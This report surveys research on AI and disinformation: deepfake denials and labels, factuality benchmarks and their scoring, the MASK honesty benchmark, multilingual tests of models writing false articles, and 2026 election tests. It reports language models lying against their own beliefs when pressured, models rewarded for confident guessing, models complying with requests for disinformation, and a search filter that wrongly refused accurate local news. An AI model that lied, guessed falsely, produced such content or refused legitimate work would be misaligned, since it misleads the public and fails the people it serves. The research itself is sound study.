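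When participants had read about the remark, the two versions of the denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Partisanship explains only part of the dividend, although Simon, Altay and Mercier expected it to be the main factor. The politician's own party responded most to the version that blamed opponents (0.28), but support also rose by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

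When participants had watched the remark on video, claims that it was fake had no significant effect in three of four comparisons. The exception, a gain of 0.14 for blaming opponents, came in November 2022. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, which might have made the claim more plausible. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. Both experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, so false claims that a real video is fake may be more effective now.

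It is unclear how much AI contributes to the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a story misinformation worked better than apologising or staying silent, but only at least as well as a plain denial, which doesn't depend on AI. To show that AI increases the dividend, researchers would have to find that "that's a deepfake" works better than "I never said that", or that either works better on people who have recently seen convincing fakes.

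Their evidence on the mechanism is mixed too. When they asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of participants who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions had found no clear effect on belief, even though support for the politician rose. Some people may have accepted that the politician said it and liked the defiance. Trust in the media didn't fall in any of the experiments. A fact-check could erase the politician's gain.

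### What labels do to belief

Warnings about AI can have a similar side effect on genuine material. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed some of the 275 American participants a warning before the official's confession. Participants rated his guilt, again from −3 to +3, as follows.

| Warning | Deepfake | Real recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
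| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29. Relative to this baseline, the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence. When the same warning was falsely applied to the real recording, it removed 36% of that recording's influence. Even the general warning made the real confession less convincing, although it didn't make participants significantly more likely to call either video a deepfake. In the experiment with the influencer, falsely labelling the real recording lowered the rating from 2.00 to 1.56, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

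The specific warning only partly worked, even on people who believed it. In the first experiment, those who accepted that the video was fake still leaned towards thinking the official guilty, at 0.87 on the scale. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that people struggle to disregard what they have seen. But they can't rule out that participants treated the confession as part of a plot because the official was fictional, much as film viewers accept that a character committed the crime on screen.

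*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* gives firmer evidence that a warning makes a deepfake seem more likely to be fake and less reliable, based on an experiment with about 1,000 participants. Perceived reliability fell more when the researchers had described the witness in the video as highly credible.

Labels on written news raise a different problem, because "AI-generated" describes where a text came from, not whether it is true. Longoni and colleagues (2022) and Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers in the United States and Britain rated headlines with this label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or people had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that AI wrote the headlines without human help. Stefkovics and Gere cite experiments in which such labels did not reduce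 belief or persuasion, so the size of the effect probably depends on the wording and the material. A publisher who honestly labels an accurate AI-assisted article can therefore lose credibility that a propagandist would keep by omitting the label.

### From a survey to a feed

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what participants saw and usually paid them to take part, whereas people on a social media feed can scroll past. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many people a falsehood will convince, but a better guide to whether AI makes a difference, since participants had to look at both the AI and the human versions. However, if synthetic images are better at making people stop scrolling, that advantage won't show up in experiments where everyone has to look.

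Experiments can distort the results in different directions. Asking people whether a story is real makes them think about its accuracy, which they may not do when scrolling a feed, so an experiment can understate belief. Showing people a claim once also can't measure the effect of several personas repeating it for weeks. On the other hand, Stefkovics and Gere removed cues such as the publisher's name, which many readers use to decide what to trust. They also warn that willingness to share in a survey isn't the same as sharing, which depends partly on a platform's ranking.

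Whether people choose to take part matters most for chatbots. If a conversation with GPT-4o moves opinion 41% more than a short message does, the message has the same total effect once it reaches 1.41 times as many readers as the chatbot has users. Far more people will probably read 200 words than discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. Hackenburg and Tappin's team call participation a critical bottleneck, because the long, detailed conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have outside a survey.

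The companies behind popular general-purpose chatbots have largely avoided that bottleneck, because hundreds of millions of people already use them every week, sometimes to discuss politics.

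## How factuality benchmarks score language models

Factuality benchmarks are the largest source of published figures on how often chatbots answer questions correctly. Of the early benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021, is the most closely connected to misinformation. Its questions target common misconceptions, so a model that learned a popular false belief in training is likely to repeat it.

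*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among several older benchmarks on which modern models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish the best models from the others. OpenAI's SimpleQA, which quickly became an industry standard after its release in late 2024, is harder because it asks about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. These questions suit a test of memory, but disinformation is rarely about such facts.

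### Short questions answered from memory

The question about the award is one of 4,326 in SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI produced the questions and graded the answers.

1. A human trainer writes a question that has a single indisputable answer, one that won't change over time, and links to a web page that supports it.
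2. The trainer looks at four answers from OpenAI's own models and keeps the question only if at least one of them is wrong.
3. A second trainer answers the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The question survives only if the two agree.
4. The model under test answers from memory.
5. Another language model compares that answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

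Short answers are easy to grade. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers graded by a model and would have graded two differently. They also had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, examined every mismatch with the benchmark's answers, and estimated that about 3% of its questions are faulty, usually because they are ambiguous or reputable sources conflict.

To get a single score, they combine two percentages. Suppose a model attempts $T$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right. Its overall accuracy is $C/N$, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted is $C/T$. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

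$$F = \frac{2C}{N+T}$$

GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38.2% of all questions right, for an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 28.9% of all questions right, for an F-score of 35.0. The scores are close, but GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Haas and colleagues, at Google, found SimpleQA repetitive and sometimes too strict. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Its grader marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The researchers removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, which left 1,073 questions. They also gave numerical answers a margin of error.

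Removing faulty questions from SimpleQA made the test easier, so SimpleQA Verified then cut it to 1,000 questions by discarding ones that three leading models had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score at release, 55.6, but because the questions were chosen partly for being ones that models fail, this doesn't mean it got nearly half of ordinary questions wrong. The score is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that can look things up, since models with search tools answered almost perfectly.

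### Long answers split into claims

A chatbot's explanation of a disease may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single mark of correct or incorrect loses most of the information. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses a language model to split each answer into "atomic" claims, short statements that contain one fact each. It then checks every claim against a reference source, originally Wikipedia. If answer $i$ contains $n_i$ claims and the source supports $s_i$ of them, the score over $N$ answers is

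$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose a parent asks whether tonic water helps against measles and gets this answer: "Tonic water contains quinine. Quinine comes from the bark of the cinchona tree. It tastes bitter. Doctors use it to treat malaria. Tonic water protects children from measles." If the score is the share of claims that are true, this answer gets 80%, even though the one false claim is the one that answers the parent's question. Without its last sentence, the answer would score 100%, but the parent still wouldn't learn that tonic water does nothing against measles.

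*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a less dramatic example of the first problem. Asked for China's largest ethnic minority, one answer correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population, while another names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer contains one false claim, so a method that weights all claims equally treats the two errors as equally bad. The paper proposes giving central claims more weight.

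For the second problem, a grader needs a list of facts that a good answer should include. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had a language model compile such lists from retrieved documents, and measured

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{listed facts that the answer covers}}{\text{all listed facts}}$$

One study tested six models on three sets of prompts and concluded that models are substantially better at precision, its name for the FActScore-style measure, than at recall. The results support this for biographies and for general prompts drawn from the web, but on the third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. All six models are small or old by current standards.

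The best model's precision on biographies was only 14%, meaning that the retrieved documents supported 14% of its claims. The other 86% were not necessarily false. Jafari and colleagues found that far more claims were unsupported than contradicted, and a true but little-documented detail lowers the score just as a fabrication does.

### Answers checked against a document

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, avoids the problem of incomplete evidence by supplying the evidence. It has 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind (2024). In each, a human writer pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) with a request, such as for a summary, and instructs the model to rely on the document alone. Language models acting as judges then check whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports what the answer says. The first check is needed because a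 model could otherwise avoid errors by giving an answer with no substance.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) passes an answer on its grounding check only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. This makes the benchmark much stricter than FActScore. If a model writes 20 claims per answer and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, its FActScore would be about 98%, but only $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of its answers would pass.

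This procedure is the same whether or not the document is true. For example, a press release from an invented clinic might say that in a trial of 400 children, those who drank a glass of tonic water every day caught measles 60% less often, and recommend the same for every child. A user then asks for a summary of the findings and the advice.

| Answer | Support in the document | Grounding result |
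| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the trial result and the recommendation as facts | Complete | Full marks |
| Repeats them, but attributes both to the clinic | Complete | Full marks |
| Repeats them, then adds that tonic water doesn't prevent measles and that vaccination does | None for the addition | Probably fails |

A lenient judge might accept the correction as common knowledge, but the user told the model not to use any. The judges' marks are reasonable for the purpose of the test. For example, a lawyer who asks for a summary of the other side's brief wants to know what it contains, not the model's opinion of it. But an answer marked "grounded" isn't necessarily true, and a reader who confuses the two could publish the first answer in the table as medical advice in a parents' newsletter.

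The distinction matters most when a chatbot searches the web, because it writes its answer from the documents the search returns. If the Pravda network has planted those documents, a model that is very good at grounding will accurately repeat their false claims.

### Four tests and their judges

In December 2025, Google combined FACTS Grounding with three other tests. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory, much like SimpleQA, but Google chose subjects that many users had shown interest in. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, which all models answer using the same search engine. Many require several steps, such as finding the earliest film by the creator of *The Sopranos*. FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images, and an answer must include the essential facts without contradicting the image or the graders' list of facts. The overall FACTS score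 is the average accuracy on the four tests.

These were some of the scores at launch, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
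| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The average hides differences between the individual tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored well above its predecessor overall but worse on grounding, by more than the margin of error. GPT-5 mini could answer very few of the questions from memory, yet beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when both could search. As of 25 March 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on search (85.6%) and memory (78.9%), and GPT-5.2 first on grounding (76.2%).

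Long answers are much harder to judge than short ones. Cheng and colleagues compared their grounding judges with human raters on 320 answers. The raters accepted 252 as grounded and rejected 68, according to counts reconstructed from the published precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Passed, of the 252 grounded answers | Failed, of the 68 ungrounded answers | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
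| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 72% |
| Passing every answer | 252 | 0 | 79% |

Both judges agreed with people less often than a rule of passing every answer would have. Because that rule would catch no ungrounded answers, Cheng and colleagues chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 wrongly failed more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

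These errors narrow the range of possible scores. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so if their error rates were the same for every model, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78% and a model with no grounded answers about 42%. A real difference of ten points would appear as less than four, and GPT-5.2's 76.2% would be almost the maximum. But these error rates can't be applied directly to every model's score, because OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the calculated minimum. Either many of its answers failed to address the request, or the judges treat some models' writing differently.

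The image judge did somewhat better. It flagged 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but 37% of its flags were on answers that people thought were fine.

Part of the difficulty may be that the grounding judges give one verdict on a whole answer. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with reference answers and produced five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. A good grading method should give lower scores as errors increase, with a correlation close to −1. Models that judged whole answers reached −0.62 to −0.74, while methods that first split the answer into claims reached −0.82 to −0.87. Better models don't fully explain the advantage, because Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 when judging whole answers and −0.83 as part of a claim-splitting method. All the models tested were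 weaker than the FACTS judges, which may handle whole answers better.

Google also has a conflict of interest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google runs a benchmark that ranks its own models against others, although it credits Google with documenting the method and keeping some questions private. Gemini models also do much of the judging. On the memory test, at least, Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of judges from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking.

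### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The FACTS score counts only correct answers, so a model loses nothing by making up an answer when it doesn't know. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring helps hallucinations persist. Developers want their models to do well on prominent benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Training towards these benchmarks pushes models to guess when they are unsure, as a student would on an exam scored the same way.

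The incentive follows from a short calculation. Say a model has a probability $q$ of being right about a question. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing is worth $q$ points on average and abstaining is worth nothing, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs $p$ points, guessing is worth $q - p(1-q)$, which is positive only when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

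With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question so that the model can adjust how readily it answers.

SimpleQA's F-score only weakly discourages guessing. The score is $F = 2C/(N+T)$, where $C$ is the number of correct answers, $N$ the number of questions and $T$ the number attempted. A guess with probability $q$ of being right adds $2q$ on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 38 gains from any guess that is more than 19% likely to be right. Kalai had pointed out this weakness to Wei and colleagues, who mention a fixed penalty for wrong answers as a remedy.

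The choice of scoring metric affects how models rank. On FACTS Parametric, o3 had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 was right more often when it answered (64% against 58%). GPT-5 abstained on 13% of the questions and o3 on 2%. In Haas and colleagues' results, GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude Opus 4 (34.9 against 28.3), but it answered about 63% of the questions wrong, compared with about 16% for Claude Opus 4. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives −28 for GPT-4o and +3 for Claude Opus 4.

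Some testers instruct models to guess when they are unsure. Since August 2026, Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page has listed results from tests that included the instruction "This is a guessing game, not a test" with every question. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so plain accuracy partly measured how cautious each model was. With the instruction, models declined less than 1% of the time on average. This is a sensible way to compare what models know, but the scores do not measure whether a model will admit ignorance to a user.

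### AA-Omniscience and its three leaders

The research firm Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure knowledge and caution together. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs a point, and abstaining earns nothing. The net score is

$$\text{net} = \text{percentage correct} - \text{percentage wrong}$$

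so it runs from −100 to 100, and zero means that a model is wrong as often as it is right. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models scored below zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partially correct, or abstentions. It estimates how often a model makes something up when it lacks the right answer.

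Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. In its results, Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

Two published figures for each model are enough to work out the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong. Those 22 were among the 32 in every 100 that weren't correct, which gives a hallucination rate of 22/32, or about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If $a$ is its percentage correct, then

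$$a - 0.11\,(100 - a) = 54, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{65}{1.11} \approx 58.6$$

and the percentage wrong is $0.11 \times 41.4$, or about 4.6.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | under 5 |
| Partial answer or none | 10 | about 37 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers about nine more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more incorrectly. Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $p$ points, the two models tie when $68 - 22p = 58.6 - 4.6p$, or $p \approx 0.54$. Someone who can easily check the answers and loses little from a wrong one might prefer Claude Fable 5.1. For a parent asking about measles, the penalty for a confident error should surely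 be higher than that, so Gemini 4 Carbon would be the safer choice, at least on questions like these.

A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of questions it gets wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is 69%, but it was wrong on 22% of the questions. A model can also have a low rate without being useful, since one that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is only 4%, but it isn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have scored above 46. This implies that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

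A net score can also stay level when a model's behaviour changes. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two effects cancelled out. The net score can even improve when a model becomes less cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

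### Scores as evidence of reliability

There is a reasonable case for taking these scores seriously. The short-answer tests' developers checked their reference answers carefully, and grading errors are too rare to explain large differences between models. Memorised test questions don't seem to be inflating the AA-Omniscience results. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, which model developers could in principle train on, but when it tested 86 models on version 1.1, average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. A model that gives more correct answers and more readily declines to guess should also give fewer accidental falsehoods to people who ask honest questions, so a good score is relevant evidence for someone like the parent who asks what quinine treats.

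A factuality benchmark score is weaker evidence about the claims that circulate as disinformation, because benchmark designers avoid disputed questions. SimpleQA requires each question to have an indisputable answer that someone could have found by the end of 2023. FACTS Parametric required human checkers to mark an answer as inaccurate if they found both supporting and contradicting information online, and kept the question only if a simple correction could solve the problem. FACTS Search excludes questions whose answers are likely to change within five years. According to Epoch AI, 18% of SimpleQA Verified is about politics, but these rules limit the political questions to settled details.

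Such rules make fair grading possible, because a grader has to know the right answer. They also exclude claims like the one Gérard Araud's video seemed to support, that missiles were hitting Tel Aviv in a particular way on a particular day. In the first hours after such a claim appears, reliable reports may not exist yet, and false ones may be the easiest to find. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that FACTS doesn't cover fast-changing information. News audits, in which testers ask chatbots about false claims now circulating, address that gap more directly.

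Search tools help models answer questions about established facts but may make them less accurate about new ones. Models with search score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified because reliable pages already contain the answers. When a topic is a data void, meaning that little reliable information about it is online, a search may return only the false claim.

A model's score can also change with the instructions it is given. One extra instruction from Epoch AI nearly eliminated abstention. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, an instruction to argue with facts made one version of GPT-4o less accurate. Checking whether a model follows an instruction to deceive requires honesty tests, which measure what it says when someone gives it a reason to lie.

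## Whether factual models refuse to write false content

To turn down a request because the claim in it is false, a language model has to get through two steps. It must recognise that the claim is false, and it must then decline to write it. Factuality benchmarks test something close to the first step but nothing of the second. Let $k$ be the share of false requests that a model recognises as false, and $d$ the share of those that it declines. If it declines nothing else, its compliance rate, meaning the share of false requests that it fulfils, is

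$$c = 1 - kd$$

A model that recognises every falsehood but never refuses to write one ($k = 1$, $d = 0$) fulfils every request, and knowing the truth may make its false content more plausible. The formula is a simplification because models also refuse some requests for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, such as hostility to a religious group.

### Lies and mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

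1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", written by a person, which gives it a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If its answers agree, they count as its belief.
3. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

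A model lies when its statement contradicts its own belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief contradicts the facts. Evading the question, refusing, or having no consistent belief doesn't count as lying. Hand labels matched the automated ones in 86.4% of 150 examples. When GPT-4o was asked afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth, its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

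*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, including open requests for disinformation, requests to finish drafts that already contain falsehoods, and situations where the model has to defend an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues found that no single kind accounted for a disproportionate number of the lies.

Among the ten prominent models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6%) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were neither honest answers nor lies.

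Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but had lower honesty scores, with a correlation of −0.60. The second figure is easy to over-read. A model can lie in this test only if it has a consistent belief to contradict, so

$$P(\text{lie}) = P(\text{belief}) \times P(\text{lie} \mid \text{belief})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of examples and lies in 60% of those, while a large model has them on 90% and lies in 50% of those. The small model then lies in 30% of all examples and the large one in 45%, even though the large one is less likely to contradict the beliefs it has. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often, and the honesty score in this correlation doesn't correct for that. The results are therefore good evidence that size alone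 hasn't made models honest, but weaker evidence that it has made them less honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later study with the same method, which also found that greater scale did not guarantee honesty, and that honesty differed a good deal among models of similar size and accuracy.

### Changing willingness and leaving knowledge alone

If a model's knowledge is separate from its willingness to lie, it should be possible to change how often it lies without teaching it anything. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) reports a test of this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When told to lie in answer to 100 questions, the model made clear false claims 68.4% of the time. After the researchers edited some of its weights, that rate fell to 8.3%, and correct answers rose from 32% to 92%. They designed the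 edit without using any of the 100 questions, so the model must already have known most of the answers. A random edit of the same size reduced the rate of false claims only to 66.5%, and an instruction to be honest reduced it to 55.7%.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also raised the honesty score of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it wrote. Developers' choices seem to matter at least as much. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model and most of the models compared with it scored around 45% on MASK, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. Developers can therefore fix a low honesty score, but a propagandist who runs an open model privately has no reason to do so.

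It is unclear how well MASK scores predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence either way, because with only 12 models a correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 to reach significance, and winning takes skill at deceiving as well as willingness. MASK also counts only explicit false statements, which is a more serious gap for disinformation. A chatbot would pass if it promoted a conspiracy theory by choosing true but suggestive facts, which some of Costello and colleagues' chatbots could do.

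### False articles about 195 countries

MASK's public results mostly cover requests in English. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' willingness to write false articles depends on the language of the request and the country in the story. They built a dataset, GlobalLies, from 440 false claims that fact-checkers had examined in 2025. The claims came from the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. They turned each claim into a request for an article and translated the request into eight languages.

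Native speakers first labelled the responses of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to the original requests. Two annotators agreed on 97% of an initial sample of 100, since it is usually obvious whether a model has written an article. Both models complied most of the time. Llama complied least often with requests about the United States, writing 68% of the false articles requested in English. For Nigeria, it wrote 69% in English, 88% in Urdu and practically all in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and practically all in Urdu. Each figure rests on only 50 to 60 requests, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gaps between languages are often much larger.

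To cover the rest of the world, Khan and colleagues replaced the country, city or person in each request with a placeholder, which they filled from a list of 6,867 names across 195 countries. They collected 669,280 responses from Llama and also used Llama to label them, after its labels had matched the human labels about 90% of the time.

| Language | Compliance, lowest to highest country | Correlation with Human Development Index | False requests flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
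| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 63–83% | −0.355 | 43% |
| French | 56–75% | −0.42 | 38% |
| Turkish | 83–93% | −0.28 | 34% |
| Arabic | 71–84% | −0.20 | 47% |
| Igbo | 65–81% | −0.15 | 9% |
| Nepali | 73–87% | −0.10 (not significant) | 42% |
| Urdu | 60–79% | −0.05 (not significant) | 50% |
| Farsi | 0–89% | 0.01 (not significant) | 32% |

In English, Llama wrote 83.3% of the requested false articles about Eswatini and 65.6% of those about the United States. The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, accounts for only about 13% of the variation between countries (a correlation of −0.355). On the fitted line, a country 0.5 lower on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, has a compliance rate only about 4 percentage points higher. In Farsi, one country's rate of zero looks like a data error and could by itself hide a correlation.

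The pattern across languages is also less consistent than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports substantially higher compliance in many lower-resource languages (those with less training text). English had the lowest rates in the human-labelled test, but in the larger test Llama complied less often in French than in English for every type of placeholder. Khan and colleagues found no significant link between a language's compliance rate and its share of mC4, a large collection of multilingual web text, though eight languages are too few to rule one out.

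The type of target mattered more than the index did. In English, Llama wrote 41% of the false articles it was asked for about public figures, 58% of those about political figures and 88% of those about religious groups.

GlobalLies can't show whether the models knew that these claims were false. Both models first came out in 2024, before most of the original claims circulated, and nobody asked them neutral questions about the same facts, as MASK would have done. If Llama declines half of the claims it recognises as false, the formula $c = 1 - kd$ implies that it recognised about 69% of the false claims about the United States and 33% of those about Eswatini. But it could also have recognised 80% of the claims about each country, then declined 43% of the recognised American claims and 21% of the Swazi ones. The compliance rates fit both explanations, although the first calls for better knowledge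 and the second for different training.

Inserting random countries into the templates also makes some claims more plausible than others. One template is about two cases of Marburg virus in a given country. Because Marburg outbreaks have occurred mainly in Africa, the claim is far more plausible for an African country than for Australia, and may occasionally be true. Two annotators checked 50 of the generated requests and agreed that two could be true, though with so small a sample the real share could be from about 0.5% to 14%. Plausibility is probably a larger concern than claims that happen to be true, because a sensational claim about disease or repression may sound more believable for a poorer country even when it is false. The choice of claims could therefore explain some of the link with the index.

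Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B were also most cautious about North America, which suggests that the bias isn't limited to one developer. But all four models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots.

### Filters and fact-checks before writing

Developers can also put a separate program in front of a model to block harmful requests. Khan and colleagues ran their false requests through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The first two flagged at most about 10% of them in any language. The third, which has a category for defamation, flagged 43% in English and 50% in Urdu but only 9% in Igbo.

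These filters sort requests by type of harm and don't check whether a claim is true. A false claim that full-time jobs have fallen isn't defamatory and fits no other obvious category, so it tends to get through. Adding a suitable category isn't enough, because a filter, like a model, has difficulty rejecting a false claim it can't identify as false. Khan and colleagues gave another filter, ShieldGemma 27B, an explicit rule against demonstrably false claims, and it flagged 6% of the requests in English and none in Igbo.

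Looking up the claim partly solves this. In another test, a model turned each request into a web search, read the five most relevant documents and blocked the request if they seemed to contradict the claim. This cut false articles by up to 53%. It worked best for claims about the United States. Searching in the region's language, such as Nepali for a claim about Nepal, often gave the best results.

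The search step also blocked true articles. Khan and colleagues had collected 400 accurate claims from the same fact-checking sites, and Llama wrote almost all of the requested articles when it didn't search first, but far fewer when it did. The model apparently treated a lack of confirmation as a contradiction, which is a particular problem for local news that few websites cover. A reporter in Yaoundé with an accurate story would be more likely to be refused than one in Washington.

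### Election falsehoods in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested more recent systems between February and August 2026. Its brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, examined what chatbots say about false claims and what content they will make. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the researchers used biographies and social media posts from people who deny election results to present six chatbots with false claims, such as claims about rigged voting machines. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed.

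The models were much less reliable on details. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the brief's finding that half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. Claude, for instance, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A strict factuality test would mark that answer down even though its main point is right.

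By contrast, every tool the researchers tried for images, video and audio produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. Most chatbots refused to help prepare such material in bulk, but Grok repeatedly helped. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, told Hendrix that the tools often added persuasive details nobody had asked for, such as government seals.

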